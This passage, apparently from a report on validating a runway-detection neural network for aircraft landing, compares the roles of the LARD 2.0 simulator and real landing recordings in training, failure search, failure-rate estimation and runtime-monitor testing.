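| Training the component | Supply rare conditions, such as night landings | Pictures from the actual camera |
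| Searching for failures | Explore combinations of modelled conditions | Incident reports and recordings that reveal other conditions |
| Measuring the failure rate | Help to plan the test | Independent landings with known conditions |
| Testing a runtime monitor | Provoke many artificial failures | Natural failures, with data from all the sensors |

Researchers can do most of the first two steps without a company's help. For example, they could write the complete test procedure for the runway camera, run it on LARD 2.0 and publish the code. A company would then know exactly what the researchers wanted to do with its recordings, and the researchers would have found most of their mistakes before the contract's time limit started.

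Estimating a failure rate requires real landings, but simulation can make a small number of them more informative. LARD 2.0 accepts flight paths from outside sources, including the position signals that aircraft broadcast. Suppose a company provides recordings of 300 real landings, and the network fails on 12 of them. If a researcher recreates all 300 in the simulator and the network fails on 10 of the same 12, the simulator is probably a good place to look for more failures of those kinds. The other two recordings are worth examining first, because they may show a hazard that the simulator lacks.
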